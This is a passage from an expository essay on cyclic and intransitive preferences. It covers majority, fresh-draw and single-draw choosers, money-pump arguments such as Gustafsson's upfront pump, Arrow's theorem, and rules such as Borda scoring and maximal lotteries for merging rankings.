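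Bar-Hillel and Margalit give an example with three gambles, A, B and C, on three equally likely states. In states 1, 2 and 3 respectively, A pays $100, $200 and $300, B pays $300, $100 and $200, and C pays $200, $300 and $100. Any standard theory of choice treats these gambles as identical, since each pays $100, $200 or $300 with equal probability. Yet A pays more than B in two of the three states, B more than C in two, and C more than A in two.

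Vuksanovic and Hildebrand calculate that if we pick three probabilities at random between 0 and 1, the chance that all three exceed one half and could come from independent quantities is about 1.1%. For distributions over rankings in general, the triangle inequality gives 1/48, or about 2.1%. The difference is larger for longer cycles. Efron's four dice reach 2/3 at every step, the most that four independent quantities can achieve. The limit is about 73% for ten independent quantities and at most 75% for any number, but the ten rotated rankings of the previous section reach 90%.

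The lower limits apply to an agent only if its valuations of the options vary independently. That might be true of a diner whose enjoyment of each dish depends on how well the kitchen prepares it that day. But the listener's moods affect all three kinds of music at once, so her pairwise probabilities can reach 2/3.

### Majority, fresh-draw and single-draw choosers

Two agents with the same distribution over rankings can choose in different ways. A majority chooser always takes the option that its majority preference favours. A fresh-draw chooser draws a new ranking at random for each comparison and takes the higher-ranked option. Block and Marschak proposed this model in 1960 and called it random orderings. A single-draw chooser draws one ranking at random and uses it for the whole series of choices.

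In the equal-weights example, the majority chooser always takes A over B, B over C and C over A. The fresh-draw chooser makes each of these choices with probability 2/3. Because it draws a new ranking for each pair, it makes all three with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27. It makes the three opposite choices, which form the reverse cycle, with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. Its chance of a cycle is therefore 9/27, or 1/3. The single-draw chooser never cycles, because all its choices come from one transitive ranking.

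A single comparison cannot distinguish a fresh-draw chooser from a single-draw chooser, because both take A over B with probability 2/3. They differ only in how their answers to different pairs are related. The fresh-draw chooser can give consistent answers that match none of its rankings. For instance, it takes C over B, B over A and C over A with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27, although it gives no probability to C≻B≻A. Each of the other two reverse rankings also has probability 2/27, so the chooser's three answers follow a ranking it does not hold with probability 2/9.

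The fresh-draw chooser can make cyclic choices even when there is no majority cycle. If all six rankings of A, B and C are equally likely, each option in a pair is preferred with probability 1/2, so no pair has a majority preference. The chooser still has to pick one option from each pair, and it is equally likely to pick either. Over the three pairs, it completes each of the two possible cycles with probability 1/8, so its choices are cyclic a quarter of the time.

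An agent that independently draws a new ranking for each choice can produce a cycle even when its majority preferences are transitive. Suppose A≻B≻C has probability 0.60, and B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B have probability 0.20 each. The majority preferences then follow A≻B≻C. The agent chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.80 each, and C over A with probability 0.40. The chance of a cycle in either direction is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.28.

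| Distribution | Majority chooser | Fresh-draw chooser | Single-draw chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weights example | always cycles | 33.3% | never cycles |
| 40/35/25 example | always cycles | 32.8% | never cycles |
| Same rankings at 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 | never cycles | 28.0% | never cycles |
| All six rankings equally likely | has no majority preference | 25.0% | never cycles |

One cyclic set of answers is therefore poor evidence of a majority cycle. For example, May's students would have been fresh-draw choosers if they had judged each pair by whichever of the three attributes came to mind, instead of counting attributes. Eight in nine of their cycles would then have run in the direction that May observed. The chance that all 17 did so would be about 13%, too high to rule this explanation out. However, if every student had chosen this way, only about nine would have ordered the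 candidates by intelligence, whereas 21 did. Some students probably kept to one attribute, like single-draw choosers.

Whether a fresh-draw chooser has cyclic preferences depends on what "prefers" means. May, quoted by Nurmi, says a person prefers A to B if she is more likely to take A when choosing between the two. By this definition, a fresh-draw chooser in the equal-weights example prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even though its answers usually form no cycle. May held that this definition does not guarantee that preferences are transitive, so only observation could show whether they are.

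### How often a fresh-draw chooser can cycle

Rubinstein and Segal (2012) proved in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* that a fresh-draw chooser with three options cycles at most 1/3 of the time, so the equal-weights example is the worst case. Let S be the sum P(A≻B) + P(B≻C) + P(C≻A). For a given sum, the product of three probabilities is largest when they are equal, so the chance of the cycle A over B over C over A is at most (S/3)³, and the chance of the opposite cycle is at most ((3 − S)/3)³. The previous section showed that S lies between 1 and 2. Within this range, the two limits add up to at most 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3, reached when S is 1 or 2.

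Butler and Pogrebna give the maximum as 8/27, but that is the maximum for only one direction of the cycle. By coincidence, 8/27 is also the correct limit for both directions together when the options are independent random quantities. In this version, which Rubinstein and Segal call random sampling, the agent draws a new value for each of the two options every time it compares them. The portfolios reach this limit because the agent cycles in one direction with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 5/9 = 20/81 and in the other with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/9 = 4/81, for a total of 8/27.

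Memory makes cycles less likely. Rubinstein and Segal consider an agent that remembers the values from its last comparison but forgets earlier ones. If it compares portfolio A with B, then B with C, then C with A, it reuses its value for B in the second comparison and its value for C in the third, but it has forgotten A's value and has to draw a new one. It cycles only if A pays $4m the first time and $1m the second, while C pays $2m. The probability of this is 2/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, half the probability without memory. If the agent starts with B, it never cycles, because B always pays $3m and so forgetting its payoff makes no difference.

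With this limited memory, the chance of a cycle is at most 1/4 for any three independent quantities. If a helper who knows the odds chooses the best order of comparison, the limit falls to 1/16 for options with two possible payoffs each. An agent that remembers every value it has drawn is a single-draw chooser and needs no helper.

Rubinstein and Segal warn that seeing few cycles does not prove that an agent has one fixed ranking and occasionally makes mistakes. With three options, an agent that draws a ranking at random for every comparison still gives transitive answers at least two thirds of the time.

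A fresh-draw chooser is far more likely to contradict itself when it has more options. Suppose it has ten options and every ranking of them is equally likely. Each of its 45 pairwise choices is then a fair coin toss, so all 2⁴⁵ possible sets of choices are equally likely, and only 10! of them are consistent with a ranking. Its chance of avoiding a cycle is therefore about one in ten million.

### Choosing from all three options at once

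A majority cycle leaves the majority chooser with no best option when A, B and C are all available. Rubinstein and Segal describe such an agent as "frozen", and suggest that it may respond by revising its preferences. The agent could instead compare two options, then compare the winner with the third. This always produces a choice, but the option left out of the first comparison always wins. If the agent compares A with C first, C wins and then loses to B. If it compares A with B first, A wins and then loses to C.

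A fresh-draw chooser has no such difficulty, because it draws a ranking and takes the top option. In the equal-weights example, it chooses each option with probability 1/3. In the 40/35/25 example, it chooses A with probability 0.40, B with 0.35 and C with 0.25. It chooses A most often when all three are available, but when B is unavailable, it chooses C over A with probability 0.60.

Butler and Pogrebna derive a limit on such choices. Any ranking that puts A first also puts A above B and above C, so the chance of choosing A from all three options cannot exceed the chance of choosing it from the pair with B or the pair with C. In the 40/35/25 example, the agent chooses A over B with probability 0.65 and A over C with probability 0.40. The probability of choosing A from all three can therefore be at most 0.40, and it is exactly 0.40.

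This limit holds only if the agent makes the three-way choice with a single draw. Suppose instead that a fresh-draw chooser in the equal-weights example compares A with C and then the winner with B, drawing a new ranking each time. C wins the first comparison with probability 2/3, and B then beats C with probability 2/3. A wins the first comparison with probability 1/3, and B then beats A with probability 1/3. B's total chance of being chosen is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, which is higher than its 1/3 chance in a direct comparison with A.

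A single-draw chooser also takes each option with the probability that the option ranks first, so one choice from all three cannot distinguish it from a fresh-draw chooser, but later choices can. If a single-draw chooser takes A from the three, it has drawn a ranking with A at the top, so it will take A over B and A over C for as long as it keeps that ranking. In the equal-weights example, a fresh-draw chooser that has just taken A from all three will take A over C only a third of the time.

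Another agent could always pick the option most likely to be the best of those available. With two options, it chooses as a majority chooser would. With three, it can still choose when the majority preferences form a cycle. A broker who earns a reward only if his portfolio beats both of the others should take A, which pays the most with probability 4/9, compared with 3/9 for C and 2/9 for B. If B were not available, he should take C.

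An agent's choice between A and C can depend on whether B is available, even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Bar-Hillel and Margalit present an example by the statistician Colin Blyth with three independent spinners, where the highest score wins. A always scores 3. B scores 2 with probability 0.56, and 4 or 6 with probability 0.22 each. C scores 1 with probability 0.51 and 5 with probability 0.49. A beats B with probability 0.56 and C with probability 0.51, and B beats C with probability 0.62, so the majority preferences are A≻B≻C. But when all three are spun together, C has the highest score 38% of the time, B 33% and A 29%.

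Blyth imagined a customer who likes three kinds of pie in this pattern. The cafeteria offers A and C every day, and he takes A, which is more likely to please him. One day it also offers B, and he takes C. A majority chooser would take A on both days. A fresh-draw chooser would usually take A when only A and C were offered, but with B also on the menu would take C more often than either A or B.

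## Whether a cyclic majority makes the agent exploitable

In the equal-weights example, a majority chooser prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, so it always prefers another option to the one it holds. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates the danger with a dean and a new recruit. The recruit has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (A). He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000 (C) because it pays far more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) to C, and A to B, because each change gains him prestige for only slightly less money. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the recruit has his original offer and $60 less, and the dean offers him C again.

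The argument that such a loss shows the recruit's preferences to be irrational has five premises:

1. The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
2. Each preference survives a small fee, so the agent would rather pay the fee and have A than have B for nothing, and likewise for the other two pairs.
3. It accepts every trade that brings it something it prefers.
4. It cares only about the option and the money it has at the end, and not about how it came by them.
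5. Knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is a sign of irrational preferences.

A majority cycle establishes only the first premise. Whether a majority still favors a trade once there is a fee depends on the individual rankings. In the equal-weights example, only two rankings put A above B. Suppose A is worth $100 more than B on one of them and only $1 more on the other. With a $2 fee, support for trading B for A falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so the agent refuses. The same happens in the 40/35/25 example, because no ranking there has a majority by itself. The agent therefore trades only if the fee is acceptable on both rankings that support the trade.

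### What each chooser pays

Suppose an exploiter charges a fee f per trade and always offers the agent the next option in the cycle: C for A, B for C, and A for B. If the agent refuses, the exploiter repeats the offer. The fee is too small to reverse any comparison in any ranking, and the agent does not think ahead.

The majority chooser accepts every offer. It pays 3f a lap for as long as the exploiter keeps going.

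A single-draw chooser that starts with A pays nothing if it drew A≻B≻C, because it refuses C. If it drew C≻A≻B, it pays f for C and keeps it. If it drew B≻C≻A, it pays 2f to trade A for C and then C for B. It always ends with its top-ranked option, so anything it pays gets it an option it prefers to A. Its average payment is f in the equal-weights example and 0.95f in the 40/35/25 example.

In the equal-weights example, the fresh-draw chooser accepts each offer with probability 2/3. It therefore needs 1.5 offers on average for each trade and 4.5 for a lap, and each lap costs it 3f. The table compares the three agents' approximate payments over 100 offers.

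| Distribution | Majority chooser | Fresh-draw chooser | Single-draw chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weights example | 100f | 67f | at most 2f |
| 40/35/25 example | 100f | 66f | at most 2f |
| Same rankings at 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 | at most 2f | 60f | at most 2f |
| All six rankings equally likely | has no majority preference | 50f | at most 2f |

With weights of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, there is no majority cycle, yet the fresh-draw chooser loses nearly as much as it does when there is a cycle. It loses money even with only two options, which cannot form a cycle. Suppose the exploiter offers only to swap A for B and B for A, and P(A≻B) is 2/3. The agent takes 1.5 offers on average to move from B to A and three to move back, so it pays 2f for every 4.5 offers. In general, if P(A≻B) is p, a round trip takes 1/p + 1/(1 − p) offers on average. Even at p = 0.99, the agent completes a round trip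 about every 101 offers, whereas a majority chooser would buy A at most once and keep it.

The fresh-draw chooser has a transitive ranking at each trade, but it is exploitable because it keeps redrawing that ranking. Gustafsson's argument does not cover this weakness, since he assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout the series of offers.

### Seeing the offers coming

An agent that knows what offers are coming can often avoid the loss. Suppose the majority chooser starts with A and knows that the exploiter will offer it C, then B, then A, stopping at the first refusal. If it reached the last offer, it would hold B and pay to swap it for A. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore leave it holding A again, three fees poorer. It would rather keep C, so it would refuse B. It can therefore accept the first offer and end up with C for one fee, which it prefers to keeping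 A. Working back from the last choice in this way is called backward induction, and for any known number of offers it leads the majority chooser to make at most one trade, provided that a refusal ends the series.

Foresight also protects a fresh-draw chooser from repeated swaps of A and B. At the last offer, it will draw a new ranking and keep or buy A with probability p, whichever option it holds. Earlier trades cannot change which option it ends up with, so it should refuse them.

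Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump. He also rules out hiding the later offers from the agent, because losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. His answer is the "upfront" money pump, in which the agent knows everything and the fee comes first. The agent starts with A. The exploiter first offers to let it pay f, keep A and hear no more offers. If it refuses, he offers B in exchange for A, and if it refuses that, he offers C. The last two trades are free, and accepting any offer ends the series. Reading the table from the top shows how the agent reasons backwards:

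| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | C |
| Second | B | C, from the third offer | B |
| First | A, less the fee | B, from the second offer | A, less the fee |

The majority chooser pays f to end up with A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. All of its rankings place A without the fee above A with the fee, but it still reaches the worse result because a different pair of rankings determines each comparison. A single-draw chooser facing the same offers refuses to pay and gets the option at the top of its ranking for free.

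The fee in the upfront pump can be very large. Suppose that, at every level of wealth, each preference holds even when the preferred option costs one cent more. The majority chooser then prefers A at a cost of $1,000,000 to B at a cost of $999,999.99, prefers B at that cost to C at a cost of $999,999.98, and so on down to A at no cost. Gustafsson describes a longer series of offers that makes an agent with such preferences pay over $1,000,000 at the start.

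Critics of backward induction object that it assumes the agent would keep choosing rationally, and trust itself to do so, even after an irrational choice. Gustafsson agrees that rationality does not require such trust. But in the upfront pump, the agent accepts the first offer and the series ends. Gustafsson therefore needs only the weaker assumption that the agent stays rational, and confident of its rationality, as long as it has made no irrational choice.

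Another objection is that paying is reasonable, because at the first offer the agent cannot make its later self refuse B and C. Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable given these preferences, but he blames the preferences, because they are why the agent cannot rely on its later self.

A cautious agent might refuse any step that could lead to a result it would never choose from the full list. It would never choose A less the fee from a list that also included A, B and C, so it would refuse the first offer in the upfront pump. Gustafsson replies that the backward reasoning in the table still applies to this agent, and he also devises a pump that such caution doesn't prevent. The agent holds a ticket that will give it A, B or C with equal probability. After the draw, an exploiter will offer to swap whatever the agent wins for the option it prefers, at a price of two cents. The agent will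 always accept, so it will have the same chance of each option as before but be two cents poorer. Knowing this, it would rather pay one cent now to prevent the later offer. Its caution rules out neither course, because both lead to a result worse than simply keeping the ticket.

### Keeping to a plan and remembering past trades

An agent could decide at the start to refuse every offer and keep to that decision. In the upfront pump, it would end up with A without paying anything. Gustafsson examines six accounts of how such an agent might work and argues that none is a good defence of cyclic preferences.

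If the agent still prefers C to A when the last offer comes, keeping to the plan means choosing against its own preference. If adopting the plan changes its preferences so that it no longer wants C, it avoids exploitation by giving up the cycle, which suggests that the cycle was the problem. The plan might instead make the agent unable to accept later offers, but this gives it an option at the start, binding itself, that the original problem did not include. If binding itself had serious enough drawbacks, it would prefer not to.

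An agent might also value keeping to its plans, or not being pumped, as an end in itself. Gustafsson considers this irrational. In the standard pump, by the time the agent holds B and can buy back A, it has already lost the chance to keep A for free. That loss is a sunk cost and should not affect its choice. A milder policy is to follow a plan unless the agent prefers to depart from it, but this does not help a majority chooser, which does prefer to depart.

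A majority chooser can protect its money in a similar way by remembering its past trades and never paying for an option it has already held. In the standard pump, it pays 2f to move from A to C to B and then refuses to buy back A. In the upfront pump, it refuses to pay for A and accepts B. Both times it ends up with B, although it would rather pay the fee and have A, so the rule works by overriding one of the preferences in the cycle.

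Gustafsson's replies concern what rationality requires, and they do not show that an agent with such a rule will lose money. He says he is not trying to prove that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. He considers them irrational if they force an agent to pay for nothing in even one possible situation, however unlikely. *There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes claims about rationality from the claim, common in AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will in fact satisfy such axioms. It also points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. A designer can build a machine that keeps to its plans whether or not philosophers consider this rational, so the upfront pump alone does not show that advanced agents will have no cycles.

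### What counts as the same option

An agent that pays to go round the cycle is not necessarily being exploited, because it might value the sequence of trades and not only what it holds afterwards. Similarly, a tourist who pays for three ferries to visit three islands ends the day where she began, with less money, but she wanted the trip. Alternatively, the agent might regard "A" and "A, when I could have had A for free" as different options. It could then consistently prefer A to B but refuse to pay for A in the upfront pump.

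If we may describe options as finely as we like, no series of choices can violate transitivity, because we can always find a description that removes the cycle. Gustafsson therefore proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

Gustafsson considers a person who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, but who would go mountaineering if the only alternative were to stay at home. Staying at home would make her a coward if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. It therefore amounts to two different outcomes, and her choices are consistent. According to Gustafsson, she may rationally care about the cowardice and not merely about which trip she turned down. But he argues that it is irrational to care whether one could have had A for free.

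This proposal makes the argument depend on a judgement about what it is rational to care about. Gustafsson acknowledges that it departs from a purely formal decision theory, which would allow an agent to care about anything. The charge of exploitation is therefore strongest against agents that value only their final holdings. The health official in the previous section is a good example, because she cares about the programme that patients eventually receive.

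### Fees that are too large and offers that never end

*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* challenges the premise that the agent would pay some small fee for each trade it prefers. If one dollar is too much, the exploiter can ask for a cent, or for a small chance of paying a dollar. Thirty coin tosses can reduce that chance to about one in a billion. But he needs a physical way to produce the chance, and some probabilities are too small for any physical process to produce. An agent's preferences could therefore be so slight that it would trade round the cycle any number of times for free but never pay any fee the exploiter could actually charge.

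Gustafsson holds that someone who strictly prefers A to B must prefer it by some margin, and so must be willing to give something up for it. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* also concedes that its agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between the three options. In any case, the objection has little force when the rankings concern things that matter. A health official who cares about saving lives, for example, would not give up a better programme to save one cent. The agent will still prefer A to B after paying a fee for A if A's advantage over B is worth more than the fee on both of the rankings that favour A.

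Some critics argue that money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers can trap even an agent that simply wants more money. Each offer adds a little to what the agent holds, and it can keep its gains by refusing the next one. But if it accepts them all, it must return everything and pay a penalty. Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require an agent with foresight to accept every offer, since the agent would then foresee the penalty and refuse the first. It forgoes some possible gain wherever it stops, but it need not pay for something it could have kept for free. The upfront pump involves only three offers, so it does not depend on a puzzle about infinity.

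### When cyclic choices make sense

The best defence of cyclic choices applies to agents that aim to pick the option that will beat the other. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give an example from Blyth with three runners. A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A gambler who wins a fixed prize for naming the winner of a two-way race should therefore bet on A against B, B against C, and C against A. These choices form a cycle, and any other set of bets would win less often.

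A money pump does not work on this gambler. If he has bet on A in a race against B, he will not pay to switch to C, because C is not running. He might pay to change the race as well as the bet. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with 0.60, and C beats A with 0.65. He would pay to swap a bet on A against B for a bet on C against A, but he would then have the best odds available and stop trading. Similarly, Butler and Blavatskyy's broker, who is rewarded for picking the better-performing portfolio, would pay to avoid choosing between C and A, where the better choice wins with probability only 5/9, but would not pay to leave a pair where it wins with probability 2/3.

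Regret can have a similar effect. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an investor who gains $800 on shares she bought the day before, $900 on shares she has not touched for months, or $1,000 on the shares she has left after selling half her holding the day before. She may prefer $800 to $900 because she is pleased with her decision to buy, and $900 to $1,000 because she would regret having sold the other half. But she may also prefer $1,000 to $800 because the extra $200 makes up for the regret. An exploiter cannot sell her these experiences one after another, since each depends on what she did the day before.

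The statistician John Pratt drew the opposite lesson from Blyth's examples. He argued that if maximising the chance of beating the rejected option leads to a cycle, we should give up that aim rather than transitivity. Bar-Hillel and Margalit side with Blyth and think people have a right to whatever aim they choose. They add that such an aim still has other disadvantages for the agent, which may end up with more if it can learn to care less about regret or winning.

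This defence does not cover every majority cycle. The health official, the novice buying a computer and May's students are choosing between options whose value does not depend on what they reject. Bar-Hillel and Margalit defend majority rule in these cases because counting which option ranks higher on more attributes is easier than working out how much each attribute is worth, just as rounding is easier than exact arithmetic. It is a reasonable approximation if the effort it saves outweighs the inconsistencies it causes. That may be true of someone who makes such a choice once, but a machine that repeats it thousands of times could lose more through inconsistency and can spread the effort of developing a better method over all of its choices.

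### A cycle as indecision

Many decisions are made only once, so there is no series of trades in which the agent could lose money. Sandmann (2023), in *Irrationality and Indecision*, gives the example of Sophie, a student who has to choose her main subject. She prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She cannot be exploited, but she wants to justify her choice to herself, and whichever subject she picks, she prefers another. She could reach an answer by comparing only two of the subjects, but she would be ignoring something she considers relevant.

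Sandmann regards Sophie as undecided, though her indecision may be temporary. She could settle for a lower standard of justification, or realise that she likes mathematics more than any of the three subjects. She might learn that a philosophy degree includes courses on quantum theory, and come to prefer philosophy to physics. She could also choose at random, giving each subject a probability of 1/3. If she thinks these solutions over and rejects them all, Sandmann considers her truly undecided.

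He distinguishes this from uncertainty about which option is best by some external standard. The health official has that kind of uncertainty. The person in the previous section who wants rest, company and progress at work is closer to Sophie, because she knows what each evening would offer her and still cannot settle on one.

Sandmann's interpretation is compatible with the view that cycles are irrational. If Sophie acted on her preferences in a long series of trades, she would be irrational and no longer undecided. If she never acts on them, they do her no harm, but she still has no reason to choose one subject over both of the others. How well this applies to a machine depends on how it chooses. A majority chooser facing a cycle is "undecided" in Sandmann's sense only if it also needs to justify its choice to itself.

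### Whether the agent or its rankings are incoherent

If an agent's majority preferences form a cycle, no utility function represents the agent as a whole, whether or not it ever pays a fee. This doesn't mean the individual rankings are flawed, since each has its own utility function. An agent that draws one ranking and uses it for every choice can have the same rankings with the same probabilities and never pay to go around the cycle.

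The health official's beliefs are consistent, so the cycle does not show that her probabilities are wrong. The only problem is treating "probably better" as a preference. Changing one of her rankings might remove the cycle, but it would misrepresent one of the aims she thinks may be right.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that preferences may never be intransitive, even when choices are. They argue that a society hardly has preferences at all, so the cycle in its votes is a product of majority rule. Likewise, a person with several criteria may have transitive preferences but choose by a simple rule that conceals them. They admit that this is hard to prove, because they know of no way to learn what someone prefers except from her choices. Their suggestion is also incompatible with the behavioural definition that Chawla and colleagues use for language models. By that definition, a machine that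 always takes A over B, B over C and C over A has cyclic preferences, even if every ranking that contributed to its choices is transitive.

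## Ways of combining the rankings that avoid the cycle

The health official whose majority preferences form a cycle still has to choose a programme, and it would help her to merge her three rankings into one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of merging rankings can satisfy five conditions, each of which looks modest. In plain words, the conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) are:

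1. The method gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
2. The result is always an ordering from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If every ranking puts A above B, so does the result.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences always prevail.
5. The result for A and B depends only on how the rankings order A and B, and not on where they place other options. This condition is known as independence.

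With only two options, majority rule satisfies all five conditions. With three or more options and at least three voters, it fails only the second. It still satisfies independence because it compares A with B by counting the rankings that put A above B, regardless of where they put C.

The standard proof of the theorem uses the same three rankings that produce the cycle. A group of voters is decisive if the result agrees with them whenever they all agree about a pair. By the third condition, all the voters together are decisive. Any decisive group of two or more can be split into two parts. Suppose one part holds A≻B≻C, the other B≻C≻A, and everyone outside the group C≻A≻B. Both parts put B above C, so the result does too. Since the result is an ordering, it must also put A above C or B above A. Only the first part puts A above C, and only the second puts B above A, so the result agrees with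 one part against all the other voters. By independence, it would agree with that part on that pair wherever the voters placed the third option, and a short further argument extends this to every pair. Every decisive group of two or more therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and repeating the split eventually leaves a single voter, who is a dictator.

### When the voters are parts of one agent

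The agent could follow its most probable ranking, which would make that ranking a dictator over the others. A dictator is objectionable in politics because the other voters have a right to be heard, but a single agent's aims have no such right. Philosophers call this policy My Favourite Theory when the rankings come from moral theories. In the 40/35/25 example, it gives A≻B≻C, which is consistent but ignores rankings with a combined probability of 0.60.

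The philosopher Susan Hurley questioned the first condition instead. A voter can change her mind about the candidates, but a moral value such as saving lives can rank a given set of options in only one way. A method for weighing an agent's values therefore doesn't need to handle rankings that those values would never produce. This helps an agent whose actual rankings have transitive majorities, but not the health official, whose rankings produce a cycle. A designer who must choose a method before knowing the agent's rankings also faces much the same problem that Arrow described for voting.

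Most ways out of the cycle give up independence, leave some pairs undecided, or use more information than the rankings contain.

| Rule | Result in the 40/35/25 example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Borda points | B≻A≻C | gives up independence |
| Dropping the weakest majority | A≻B≻C | gives up independence |
| Maximal lottery | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | gives up independence and chooses at random |
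| Averaging utilities | depends on the utilities | needs a common scale |
| More than two thirds required | B over C only | leaves two pairs undecided |
| Unanimity required | no preferences | leaves every pair undecided |

### Borda points

With three options, Borda's method gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. A single agent can multiply the points by the probability of each ranking:

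- A: 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05
- B: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.10
- C: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.85

B wins with the highest score. The scores are numbers, so options can tie but cannot form a cycle. An option's score equals the sum of its probabilities of ranking above each of the others. B ranks above A with probability 0.35 and above C with probability 0.75, which gives it a score of 1.10. Its large lead over C makes up for losing to A.

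The agent therefore ranks B above A, although A is above B with probability 0.65. This result depends on where the rankings place C. If B≻C≻A became B≻A≻C, every ranking would still order A and B as before, but A's score would rise to 1.40 and A would win. As Condorcet found, an option that beats every other by a majority can lose under Borda's method. It cannot come last, though, because its pairwise probabilities all exceed one half, so its score is above average.

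In elections, Borda's method also rewards dishonesty, since voters can help their favourite by ranking its main rival last. Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people. Rankings by attributes such as looks or wealth aren't chosen strategically, so this weakness matters for a single agent only if the rankings come from parts of the agent that can anticipate how it will use them.

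### Dropping the weakest majority

Another approach is to keep as many of the majority preferences as possible. In the 40/35/25 example, the majorities are 0.75 for B over C, 0.65 for A over B and 0.60 for C over A. Dropping the weakest, C over A, leaves A≻B≻C. With more options, the agent can go through the majorities from strongest to weakest, keeping each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept.

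For three options, this rule finds the ranking that agrees with the agent's own rankings on the most pairs. A≻B≻C agrees with a ranking drawn from the distribution on 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.80 pairs on average, compared with 1.70 for B≻C≻A and 1.50 for C≻A≻B.

The agent has to put A above C, although C is above A with probability 0.60. A small shift in probability can also change the result abruptly. When only the three rotations have any weight, the most probable ranking always contradicts the weakest majority, so the rule returns that ranking. Moving 0.03 of probability from A≻B≻C to B≻C≻A would make their weights 0.37 and 0.38, and A would fall from first place to last.

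### Maximal lotteries

In 1965, the French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed a rule for choosing an option at random, with probabilities that come from a game. Two players each name an option without knowing the other's choice. A referee then draws a ranking from the agent's distribution, and the player whose option ranks higher wins a dollar from the other. If both name the same option, neither pays.

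In the 40/35/25 example, a player who names A against B wins with probability 0.65 and loses with probability 0.35, for an average gain of $0.30. B gains $0.50 on average against C, and C gains $0.20 against A. As in rock, paper, scissors, a player who always names the same option will lose to an opponent who notices. But a player can be safe by naming A, B and C at random with probabilities a, b and c that break even against every option:

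- Against A: 0.20c − 0.30b = 0
- Against B: 0.30a − 0.50c = 0
- Against C: 0.50b − 0.20a = 0

The probabilities must also sum to one, so a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3. This is the maximal lottery. No other way of choosing has a better than even chance of producing a higher-ranked option, if we count choosing the same option as half a win. A maximal lottery exists for any number of options. If one option beats each of the others by a majority, the lottery always chooses it.

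When three options form a cycle, the lottery's chance of picking each one depends on the margin between the other two. A has the highest chance here because B beats C by the widest margin. This rule can make an option less likely to be picked when it does better against another. For the earlier distribution that gives all six rankings some weight, the lottery picks A and C with probability 0.4 each and B with probability 0.2. Suppose the 0.05 on B≻A≻C moves to A≻B≻C. A now does better against B and no other pairwise margin changes, but A's chance falls to 1/3 and C's rises to 1/2. In the game, naming C becomes more useful when A is stronger, because C beats A.

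Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's confidence in it. The right choice is the one the parliament would reach. Their preferred version uses proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If all the delegates voted for their favourites, A, B and C would win with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, as with a single-draw chooser, but delegates who can bargain might settle on something else.

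### Why the list of options must stay fixed

Borda's method, dropping the weakest majority and the maximal lottery all pick the option the majority prefers when there are only two options. An agent that applies one of them only to the two options in front of it therefore still chooses by majority, and an exploiter can lead it round the cycle as before.

To avoid the cycle, the agent has to rank the full list of options in advance and judge every trade by that ranking. With the maximal lottery, it has to draw one option from the full list, once, and keep to it. Giving up independence means that the agent must take C into account even when it is only choosing between A and B.

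The agent must then decide which options to list, and Borda's method is sensitive to that decision. Suppose the list also includes "A less a small fee", as in the upfront money pump. Every ranking places it just below A. With four options, first place is worth three points, and the scores become 2.05 for A, 1.45 each for B and C, and 1.05 for A less the fee. A now beats B, because A gains a point from every ranking, while B gains one only from the ranking that places it above A. Adding an option the agent would never choose has changed its choice. The other two rules give the same results as before.

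### Averaging utility functions

The rankings do not show how much better one option is than another, but utility functions can. If the agent has a utility function for each ranking, it can average these functions, weighting each by the probability of its ranking. The average gives every option a single number, so the resulting preferences are always transitive. Borda's method is the special case in which the first, second and third options in every ranking have utilities of 2, 1 and 0.

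The answer depends on the utilities, however. Both sets in the table fit the official's three rankings.

| Aim | Probability | First set: A, B, C | Second set: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving lives | 0.40 | 10, 9, 0 | 10, 1, 0 |
| Helping the worst off | 0.35 | 0, 10, 1 | 0, 10, 9 |
| Freedom | 0.25 | 1, 0, 10 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Weighted average | | 4.25, 7.10, 2.85 | 4.25, 3.90, 5.65 |

B wins with the first set because it saves almost as many lives as A. C wins with the second because it saves almost as many lives as B and does almost as much for the worst off. The official cannot determine from the rankings alone which set is right.

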